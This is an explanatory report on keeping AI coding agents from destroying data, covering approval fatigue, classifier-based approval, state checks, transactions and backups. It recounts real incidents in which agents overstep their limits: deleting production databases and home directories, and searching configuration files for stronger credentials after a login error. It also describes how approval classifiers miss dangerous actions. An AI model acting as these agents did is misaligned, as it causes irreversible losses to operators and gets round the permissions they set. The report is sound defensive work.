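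If an agent's credential covers only a test environment, the service will reject any request to delete something in production, however the agent phrases it and however certain the agent is that deletion is correct. The agent can still destroy everything in the test environment, and the limit fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case inside Anthropic, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Narrow permissions therefore protect production only if the agent cannot read stronger credentials.

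The service itself can also refuse a deletion, delay it or require someone else to confirm it. Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete something until someone turns the setting off. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the developer Alexey Grigorev turned it on after Claude Code deleted the production database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. He enabled it both in his Amazon cloud account and in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from configuration files. An agent that can edit those files and change the account settings can remove both protections, so turning them off should require a credential the agent does not have.

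After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups. Railway promised to make it clearer how much access a new token gives, but had not yet done so when he wrote. Its Guardrails feature let administrators disable certain actions for other team members, but the two actions it covered at that point concerned public network access, not deletion.

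The outside confirmation that Crane wanted would have protected PocketOS even if nobody noticed the deletion for a week, but it would also have stopped automated scripts that rely on the API to run requests unattended. Delaying deletions lets those scripts keep working. In the inequality, a delay raises *r*, the recoverable share, rather than *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and it adds almost no overhead per deletion. But it helps only if someone notices in time, and it covers only volume deletions, so it doesn't protect against an agent that connects to the database and empties its tables.

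### Approval fatigue

Requiring human approval works only if the person reviewing pays attention. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. A high acceptance rate does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

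Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful with their own production systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic system.

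With *d* at 0.136, asking about the irreversible deletion in the earlier example is worth $136, and even at 0.05 it is worth $50. Asking about the deletion with a good backup is worth only $1.36, less than the $5 that each request costs in the example. Inattentive reviewers are therefore a reason to stop asking about recoverable actions, but not about irreversible ones. Requests about recoverable actions may also use up the attention that irreversible ones need. If 50 routine requests lower *d* from 0.17 to 0.05 just before an action with an expected loss of $1,000, they cost $120 in lost protection, which adds $2.40 to the $5 cost of each request.

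Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The researchers recruited participants through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the 61% may not apply to developers in general.

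Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to finish the work, so software should not treat it as permission to approve similar actions in future. It suggests that approval requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

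People seem to engage more with requests to approve a whole plan than with requests to approve a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections were probably about style or approach rather than danger. Still, users see plans less often than commands and can read them more easily, so plan approval may be a better time to ask whether the agent should delete anything at all.

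### Approval by a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier (a second language model) decides whether to allow an action. Claude Code can normally read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's original tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

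The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a bad action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. So it sometimes cannot determine where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

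When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If it is running without a user interface, it shuts down instead.

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies widely between tests:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent at Anthropic went beyond its task | 17% |
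| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| Server administration tasks with deliberately unclear requests | 81% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

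The 81% comes from a study by Ji and colleagues, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave an agent jobs such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling running tasks, and varied how clearly the request identified the target. Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those. The harness allowed many actions automatically, without sending them to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check. A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and a stricter view of what the user had authorised would produce more misses. The study tested an early version of auto mode, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warned that unclear requests could let risky actions through.

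Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm to production systems that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work and a language model graded the harm.

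An automatic classifier seems better than a person clicking through dozens of requests, but it hasn't been shown to beat a careful person looking at a few. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It makes sense to let the classifier check routine commands and keep human approval for the few actions with large, irreversible effects.

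### Commands that hide their effects

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful command if the request does not show what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in real products show only the raw command on a single line. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under "clean", so the same command may remove temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another.

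*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and then runs the command with the network switched off. It gives a language model a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

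They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool:

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode, using an OpenAI model as the classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
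| Caper's model, given only the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, given predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, given observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing the effects, Caper's model prevented much of the harm, but only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts. Having the model predict the effects did not solve this, because its predictions of what the tool would do remained uncertain. With the observed effects, it could distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In one task, a database update secretly dropped three tables, and the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. Caper blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The auto mode result does not measure Anthropic's own product, because Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced its classifier model.

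Caper can only undo changes inside its container. If an agent sends a deletion request to a cloud provider, Caper can report the attempted connection but cannot show what the provider would delete. Letting the request through to find out would cause the damage. Only the provider can preview or delay such an action, so protection in the service matters even when the harness has a good gate.

### More cautious models

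Developers also train models to avoid destructive actions. OwnYourAI reproduces an OpenAI table in which the score for avoiding them rises from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of tests passed, the newest of these models still failed 12%. The tests probably include many situations where a model is likely to delete something, so 12% is not the failure rate in everyday use.

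In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model. One user reported that it wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup, and another lost a production database when it ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not requested. According to the article, the model had full access and no sandbox in all the reported deletions. These are only a few public complaints, but they show what can happen when the model's own judgement is the last safeguard.

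In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, so such results are limited evidence of how they behave in real use.

An approval gate would still be worthwhile if the chance of a mistake were halved. In the first example, *p* would fall from 0.5% to 0.25% and the benefit of asking from $600 to $300, which is still 60 times the $5 cost of a request. The chance of a mistake would have to fall by a factor of 120 before asking stopped being worthwhile. A more cautious model can justify fewer requests about recoverable actions, but an irreversible action can do lasting harm the first time it goes wrong, as it did at PocketOS.

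## What should be checked before a destructive action runs?

Approval protects an operator only if the reviewer knows what the action will affect. Alexey Grigorev was watching when Claude Code proposed the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club database in February 2026, and he let it run because it sounded logical. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, shows that he was relying on a list that had changed a few minutes earlier.

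Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, which records everything it has created in a "state file". He had left that file on his old laptop, and without it Terraform planned to build everything again. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off permission checks, and the agent began carrying out the plan before he had taken in the number. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates it had just created.

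While the agent worked on this, Grigorev copied an archive of the Terraform files from the old laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the record of the duplicates with the record of production. It then suggested finishing the job with `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the record. The command removed the database, the private network and the load balancers, and Amazon took a day to restore the database.

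Fortune (2026) blamed a setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but not the deletion. When `terraform destroy` ran, the record matched production, but Grigorev thought it still listed only the duplicates. Terraform can list what it is about to destroy, and a list printed then would have included the production database.

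### What a state check has to establish

A state check has to answer five questions, and each answer should come from the system that the action will change:

| Question | Where to read the answer | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which environment is this? | The account or database itself, over the connection the action will use | The agent's memory of where it is working, or the name of a configuration file |
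| Which object does the name or path refer to? | The full path after the computer has filled in variables and followed links, or the provider's permanent identifier | A variable name or a familiar folder name |
| What does it contain? | A new listing or count | What it contained when someone created it |
| What depends on it? | The provider's list of attached services, the database's links between tables, and access logs | Finding no mention of it in the project's code |
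| Is the reading still current? | A version number that the system compares when the action runs | A plan from earlier in the session |

An agent's memory is the text of its conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, and that text doesn't update when the system changes. Grigorev's agent could have had a correct list of duplicates in its conversation and still destroyed production, because the command took its targets from the state file.

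A configuration file can connect a command to a different system than the person or agent running it expects. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, cites a case in which an agent received a request about one field and dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which holds connection settings, pointed at production, and the database tool did not check for this.

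Dependencies are the hardest of these to establish, because a search can miss them. A provider can list the services currently attached to a storage volume, which would have been enough at PocketOS, but not a report that someone runs once a quarter from their own computer. Administrators therefore sometimes disconnect a resource and wait for complaints before they delete it. If something turns out to need a volume, they can usually reconnect it easily, whereas they could not undo a deletion.

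### The wrong environment

The July 2026 accident with Claude Opus 5 began with a command that sounds harmless. A developer had connected the agent directly to a personal website's production database, hosted by the company Supabase. Antipov reports that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and structural changes to a database are called migrations.

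To make such comparisons, older versions of Prisma could replay the project's past migrations in a scratch copy called the shadow database, which they wiped at the start of every run. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 production tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables that the folder did not mention disappeared completely. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) notes that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

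A filter that looks for dangerous words would probably have let this command through, and a person might have too. Nothing checked whether the database at that address was disposable. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the same address for the main and shadow databases, and a program could enforce that by comparing the two. But a hosted database often has several addresses, so two different addresses can lead to the same data.

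It is safer to check a label stored in the database itself. An operator can add a small table to each database containing the word "test" or "production", and deny the agent permission to edit it. Before a wipe, the harness connects to the exact address in the command and reads the label. It should proceed only if the label is "test", so that a missing label blocks the action. Labels can be wrong, because copying a database copies its label, and a test database promoted to production keeps the label "test" until someone changes it. The provider's own identifier for the database or account does not have this problem, so the harness should check that too where it can.

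Madden, who writes for Prisma and has an interest in promoting its product, argues that the tool should make such mistakes impossible. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of a database's structure, without connecting to any database. The July accident could not happen in the same way, but Madden acknowledges that an agent with the production password can still open its own connection and delete the tables directly.

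### The wrong path

On a computer's file system, the object that a command deletes depends on how the computer interprets a path. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders. The last, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's entire home directory, which holds their personal files. Gizmochina (2026) describes a similar accident on Windows. A user asked for a script to remove temporary Python folders, and an error in its quotation marks reduced the path to a single backslash. Windows interprets that as the top of the current drive, so the script deleted the contents of the F: drive.

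In both cases, a program could have converted each path to its full form and compared it with the folder where the agent was allowed to delete things. The home directory and the top of a drive both fail that test. The program has to resolve any redirections before comparing, because one folder can have several paths. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had redirected the Downloads folder from the C: drive to D: reports losing about 240 GB to an agent, including files in that folder. A rule that protected only the C: path would not have protected those files.

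Variables are also a risk because the same name can stand for different things at different moments. The developer Sebastien Guillemot apparently lost his home directory this way in August 2026, after asking Claude Fable to keep agents from filling his disk with temporary files. According to his thread, *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), Anthropic's safety system switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, which found that a link inside the temporary folder could lead a cleanup to delete files elsewhere. To prevent this, Opus 4.8 wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder, but then tested it on his home directory.

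The accounts differ on what happened next. Guillemot writes that the test tried to delete the home directory and the script failed to prevent it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the check correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous. The agent then cleaned up after the test using the same variable name, which still held the path of the home directory, so the cleanup deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from copies and fragments elsewhere.

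If Tom's Hardware is right, the cleanup bypassed the safe script by using a separate command, and the script protected only deletions that went through it. Checking the variable's value immediately before the cleanup would have caught the mistake. On either account, the agent should have run the test in a container without access to the real home directory, or replaced the delete command with one that only printed the path. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, which is possible, but one case isn't enough to tell.

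GPT-5.6 has made a similar mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then accidentally deleted the real home directory. One possible cause is that some harnesses start a new shell for each tool call, so if the model changed `$HOME` in one call and deleted `$HOME` in the next, the variable would already have returned to its usual value. Using a new folder with a unique name avoids this problem because the cleanup command never has to mention `$HOME`.

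### Previews and limits

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. `terraform plan` works this way, and so do options in many tools that delete or copy files. A person or program can then inspect the targets before the command runs. A limit on the number of objects affected is a cruder check, but it doesn't require knowing what the objects are. The operator states how many objects the action should affect, and the harness stops the action if it would affect many more.

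Such a limit would have prevented the loss of 48,218 working files in September 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, and to test them on copies without touching the originals. Ten went smoothly, but the eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote a script to remove the old copy.

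The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to other folders, in this case the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but that a junction is not a symbolic link. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the safeguard covered the junctions but missed the folders below them. The Reddit post behind both reports is no longer available. In either case, the script passed through the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including the stored history that might have restored them. TechRadar gives the same total, of which 48,218 were live files.

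Suppose the operator had set a limit of 8,000 files, a little above the size of the old copy. There are two ways to apply it:

| How the limit works | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| The script lists every file first and compares the total with the limit | It finds 55,550 files and stops before deleting any |
| The script counts as it deletes and stops at the limit | It stops after about 15 seconds at the average speed, with at most 8,000 live files gone |

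Counting first is clearly better, but even the running limit would have saved at least 40,000 of the live files.

The expected number of files has to come from somewhere other than the cleanup script. If the agent had measured the old copy with the script's method, it would have found 55,550 files and might have set the limit above that. A record of how many files the copy contained when it was created would have been a better source.

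The preview, however, should use the same method as the deletion. If a preview had skipped junctions and the deletion had followed them, the preview would have shown only 7,332 files and everyone would have been falsely reassured. A program can avoid this by saving the preview as a list of full paths and deleting only what is on the list. Prisma 8 does something similar for changes to a database's structure. Madden writes that accepting a destructive update in advance covers only the operations in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column, whereas the older option accepted whatever data loss occurred.

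Some previews make changes themselves. The command in the July accident only had to produce a comparison, but doing so required wiping a database. An operator should find out how a preview works before letting an agent use it freely.

Limits also need to count the right things. At PocketOS the agent deleted one volume, which a limit of ten volumes would have allowed. The harness would have had to count what the volume contained. Madden shows a sample configuration for Prisma 8 with a limit of 10,000 rows per query, which would let an agent delete the July website's 130 tool entries. The same configuration blocks any DELETE command without a WHERE clause, the part that specifies which rows to delete. This catches a common mistake, but a rule that only checks for the clause would allow a WHERE clause that matches every row. A limit based on the task is much tighter. Grigorev expected five or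 six new resources, so a limit of ten would have stopped the first plan before it created anything.

A trial on a copy gives more information than a list. Madden describes a planned service that will duplicate a production database and run the migration on the duplicate first, and says this will show "with certainty" whether the migration is safe. That claim is too strong, because a trial can show that the migration runs without errors and what it removes, but somebody still has to decide whether those things should be removed. The real database may also have changed by the time the migration runs on it.

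### The gap between checking and acting

A check's result may no longer be true if the system changes before the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents lengthen the time between the check and the action because the model has to produce another tool call, which can take several seconds, and a request for approval may wait for hours. In Grigorev's case, the agent itself changed the state file during that time.

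A conditional write makes the check part of the action, so the data can't change between the two. Suppose a customer's record has a version number that goes up with every change. An agent reads version 3 and decides that the record is obsolete. It then tells the database to delete the record only if it is still at version 3. If a colleague has updated the record in the meantime, the version no longer matches and the database deletes nothing. The agent has to read the record again and reconsider.

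Several common tools work this way. Git can block an overwrite of a shared history if somebody has added to it since the agent last checked. Terraform can save a plan to a file and won't carry it out if the state file has since changed. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates, Terraform would have rejected it after the archive replaced the record. The agent could still have made a new plan, but it would have listed the production database, so a limit on the number of resources or a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

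Prisma 8 applies the same principle to whole databases. Each database carries a marker that identifies the version of its structure, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. Prisma does not run the migration if the two do not match. Madden writes that this also stops a migration aimed at the wrong database. It does so only when the databases are at different versions. Staging and production databases can easily have the same structure, and because the check compares only versions, it would then allow the migration on either.

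A lock also closes the gap, by preventing anyone else from changing the data until the action is finished. This is simpler to reason about, but other people have to wait. If an agent locks a table of bookings and then asks for approval, customers may be unable to book until someone answers. The person should therefore approve the action first, and the program should hold the lock only while it repeats the check and acts.

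### Deleting 412 rows

A database transaction groups several commands so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose a car-rental company wants to delete cancelled bookings from before 2024. A count finds 412, and a manager approves their deletion. The harness first confirms that it is connected to the intended database and then runs:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings
  WHERE status = 'cancelled'
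  AND pickup_date < '2024-01-01';
-- the database returns the number of rows deleted
COMMIT;    -- if the number is 412
ROLLBACK;  -- if it is anything else
```

BEGIN opens the transaction. After the DELETE, the rows are gone for this connection, but other users normally still see them. The database returns the number of rows it deleted, and the program compares it with 412. COMMIT makes the deletion permanent, while ROLLBACK cancels it. If the agent had written OR instead of AND, the command would match every cancelled booking and every old one. The database might return 9,870, and the program would roll back the deletion.

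The procedure above checks the row count returned by the DELETE itself. A count taken just before the DELETE could be out of date, even within the same transaction, because many databases by default let other people change rows between the two commands. The database also locks the deleted rows until the transaction ends, so nobody can alter them during the check.

The number of rows can match even if the wrong rows are deleted. Between the manager's approval and the deletion, a clerk might reinstate one old booking and cancel another. There would still be 412, but nobody would have approved deleting one of them. The program can guard against this by saving the identifiers of the 412 approved bookings and comparing them with the identifiers of the deleted rows, which some databases can return. If the contents of a booking also matter, the program can compare version numbers too.

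A correct count also doesn't confirm that the program is connected to the right database, because a test database restored from last night's backup would probably contain the same 412 bookings.

Transactions have limits that an agent can easily run into:

- Some harness tools open a new connection for every call. If the agent sends BEGIN in one call and DELETE in the next, the deletion is not part of the transaction and takes effect at once.
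- Deleting a booking may automatically delete its payments from another table, and the number returned usually leaves those out. The program has to count the payments separately before it commits.
- Some commands cannot be rolled back. In MySQL, a widely used database, dropping a table takes effect immediately even inside a transaction.
- A rollback restores only the database. If the deletion caused another program to email the customers, they still have the emails.

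Ordinary file systems have no equivalent for a folder of 50,000 files. A program can save a list of paths and check each one again just before deleting it, but if it stops halfway, the files it has already deleted stay deleted.

### Who should write the check?

An agent that is wrong about the system will often write a check that is wrong in the same way. In September, the agent knew that links were a danger and wrote a safeguard against them, but according to Centrum.cz it did not account for the difference between junctions and symbolic links. If it had also tested whether the old copy contained links to live files, it would probably have looked for symbolic links again and found none. An agent that believes a volume belongs to staging because of its name may confirm this by checking the name.

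Checks written by the agent can still catch slips, such as a stray `~/` at the end of a command. To catch the agent's mistaken beliefs, the operator needs a check that does not start from the agent's account of the situation. The harness can take the target from the tool call, read the environment and contents from the real system, and get the expected number from the person who asked for the work. POLAR, the gate that searches for undo steps, already reads the state this way.

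Operators can make mistakes too, and a check that has never blocked anything may not work. Operators can test it by first replacing the deletion with a command that only prints what would have been deleted, then giving the check a target it must refuse, such as the production database or the home directory.

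## What makes a backup or restore point usable?

No check catches every mistake, so operators also need an earlier state they can restore. A saved copy helps only if it survives whatever destroyed the original and still holds good data when somebody discovers the damage. PocketOS had backups on the volume that its agent deleted, and the agent that removed 48,218 working files also removed the Git history that might have restored them.

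### What each kind of copy survives

People use the word "backup" for several arrangements that protect against different things:

| Kind of copy | What it is | What it survives | What it may not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copy | The same data on two or more disks or servers, which the system updates together | The failure of one disk or server | A deletion or bad edit, which quickly reaches every copy |
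| Snapshot | The state of a disk or database at one moment, usually with the same provider | Later changes to the data | Deletion of the disk, database or account |
| Backup | A separate copy in another place | Loss of the original | Loss of the account or site that holds the backup |
| Version history | Successive saved versions of files, as in Git | Bad edits to files that someone had saved in it | Deletion of the folder that holds the history |
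| Database branch | A second, writable version of a database that starts from the original's state at one moment | Mistakes in the original, and the original survives mistakes in the branch | Deletion of the project that holds both |

Redundancy does not replace a backup, though the two are easy to confuse. RAID, which commonly spreads data over several disks, keeps a server running when a disk fails. But if an agent deletes a file, the file disappears from the whole set of disks. Tom's Hardware makes this point in its report on the Swedish television season that disappeared in October 2026.

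Snapshots protect against more, but the provider may delete them along with the thing they copy. Amazon's managed database service, for example, normally deletes a database's automatic backups with the database, unless whoever deletes it chooses to keep them. It keeps manual snapshots. An operator should find out which rule applies before giving an agent permission to delete anything.

A database branch is most useful before any damage occurs, because the agent can try a structural change on the branch while customers continue to use the original. If the change goes wrong, the operator can delete the branch. This doesn't help if the agent connects to the original by mistake.

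### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment to which an operator can restore the system. Any work done between that moment and the damage is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again. PocketOS had to choose between a recent recovery point and a short recovery time. Its old backup got customers working quickly but lacked three months of records, while restoring the current data took about two days.

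Suppose a company takes a snapshot of its database every six hours, at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00, and keeps each one for 14 days. At 17:00 on 1 June, an agent wrongly deletes 300 customer records. The outcome depends on when somebody notices:

| Someone notices | Newest snapshot without the damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At 17:10 the same day | Noon on 1 June | The company can go back to noon and loses about five hours of work |
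| On 11 June | Noon on 1 June | The 300 records still exist, but going back to noon would also erase ten days of later work |
| On 1 July | None | The oldest snapshot dates from 17 June, 16 days after the deletion |

With this schedule, restoring from a clean snapshot loses at most six hours of the work that came before the deletion. After 30 days, no clean snapshot remains. If someone discovers the deletion later than that, every available snapshot will lack the 300 records, even if all the snapshots ran on time and are intact.

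A company should keep snapshots for longer than a mistake could go unnoticed. Fourteen days is long enough for an empty website, which customers report within minutes, but far too short for a wrong tax code, which nobody may look at until the accountant prepares the quarterly figures.

More frequent snapshots reduce lost work, and many databases can reduce it further by keeping a log of every change. The operator restores a snapshot and then replays the log until just before the mistake. In the example, the company could return to 16:59 and lose almost nothing. It would need the exact time of the deletion, which it can find in the harness's record of tool calls. It would also need a log that goes back to the snapshot and that the agent has not deleted.

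Recovery time depends on people as well as machines. Copying back 500 GB at 100 MB per second takes about 83 minutes. Before that, someone has to notice the problem, choose a snapshot and find the backup system's password. PocketOS waited two days for its data, though Railway says the restoration took Railway's staff only 30 minutes.

### Storage the agent cannot delete

An agent with administrator credentials can usually delete an account's snapshots as easily as its data. It might do so during ordinary work. For example, an agent told to reduce a storage bill might delete hundreds of old snapshots as waste.

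Keeping backups in a separate account prevents this, as long as the agent has no credentials for that account. A backup program in the separate account can read the production data and save its own copy, so nothing in the production account needs permission to write to or delete from the backup account. The operator should also keep the backup account's credentials off any computer the agent uses, because the agent might find them there, as the PocketOS agent found its token.

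Write-once storage prevents a saved copy from being changed or deleted until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service offers this as Object Lock, which has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a copy early, so the operator must not give the agent that permission. In compliance mode, not even the account owner can delete the copy before its date, except by closing the account.

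The lock also applies to the operator. Someone who locks the wrong 100 TB in compliance mode for ten years will have to keep paying to store it, so setting a lock can itself be irreversible. Starting with a short period and not letting the agent control the setting are sensible precautions.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the copies are usable. If an agent corrupts a table on Monday and the backup program runs on Tuesday, write-once storage preserves the corrupted table. If an agent turns off the backup program, the operator may not find out until the last good copy is months old. The second account should therefore raise an alarm when an expected copy fails to arrive. An encrypted backup also becomes useless if the agent deletes the only key that decrypts it.

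### Confirming the copy before the action

A nightly backup may be many hours old when an agent deletes something. Taking a fresh copy first reduces the loss, but only if the copy is complete before the deletion begins. Cloud providers often accept a snapshot request immediately and finish the copying later. The harness should wait until the provider lists the snapshot as complete rather than accept the agent's statement that it has made one.

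Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy makes an action restorable only if the harness confirms the copy before the action runs. The operator must also declare what to save, how to put it back and how long to keep it, and the harness must record where the copy is. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a failed copy with four text files, and the harness withheld the edit every time.

The operator has to work out what the whole system needs to run, because a copy of one file does not make the agent's other effects reversible. A database backup may leave out the photographs that customers uploaded, which many websites store elsewhere, or the settings that connect the photographs to the database. Backups taken at different times may also be inconsistent with each other. If the operator restores bookings from a snapshot taken at noon and payments from one taken at 12:05, the system may contain payments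 for bookings that are missing.

### Restore tests and the lost season of The Challenge

A recent successful restore is the only good evidence that an operator can restore a backup. In a useful test, the tester restores an existing backup to an empty, isolated system, where it cannot overwrite production or contact customers. The tester then starts the application, checks that it works, and compares the number of records with a count from the time of the backup. The date of the newest record gives the real recovery point, and timing the restore gives the recovery time. If the database has since moved or gained new tables, a test from last year is weak evidence that it can still be restored.

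In October 2026, a Swedish television production reportedly lost its finished edit and had no working backup. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet that the edit of The Challenge, a reality competition, disappeared about a month before its premiere. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project. Aftonbladet put the loss at "several hundred days of work", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

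The broadcaster, TV4, disputes that an agent was to blame. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said no AI agent had acted on its own and the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. That afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

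News reports differ on how firm the denial was. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says Lindqvist did not rule out AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found no AI involvement. Both could be right, since Lindqvist's first statement was narrower than TV4's later one. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so the case is weak evidence that an agent deleted anything.

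Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but no usable copy of the edit did, so the editors had to recut the whole season. The premiere moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027, at least 40 days later. Neither company has explained how the backup failed. A trial restore would have exposed a backup that had stopped running or had left out the edited project, but it might not have exposed one that copied deletions from the main server.

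An untested backup should also count for less when an operator decides whether to ask for approval. In the earlier example of the $200,000 storage volume, a backup that recovers 99% of the loss reduced the benefit of asking from $600 to $6, assuming the restore works. If the restore has a 5% chance of failing completely, the benefit rises to about $36, and at 30% it is about $184. These figures are illustrative, but they show that an unreliable backup can make asking clearly worthwhile even when it would seem barely worthwhile if the restore were certain to work.

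### What coding agents can undo

Many coding agents have an undo feature. Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, and the user can rewind to an earlier prompt by choosing it from a menu. The checkpoint covers only changes the agent made with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding cannot undo changes made by shell commands, so it will not restore a folder the agent deleted with `rm`. In its guide for developers building agents on the same software, Anthropic mentions an exception for files that an editing tool had also modified in the main conversation.

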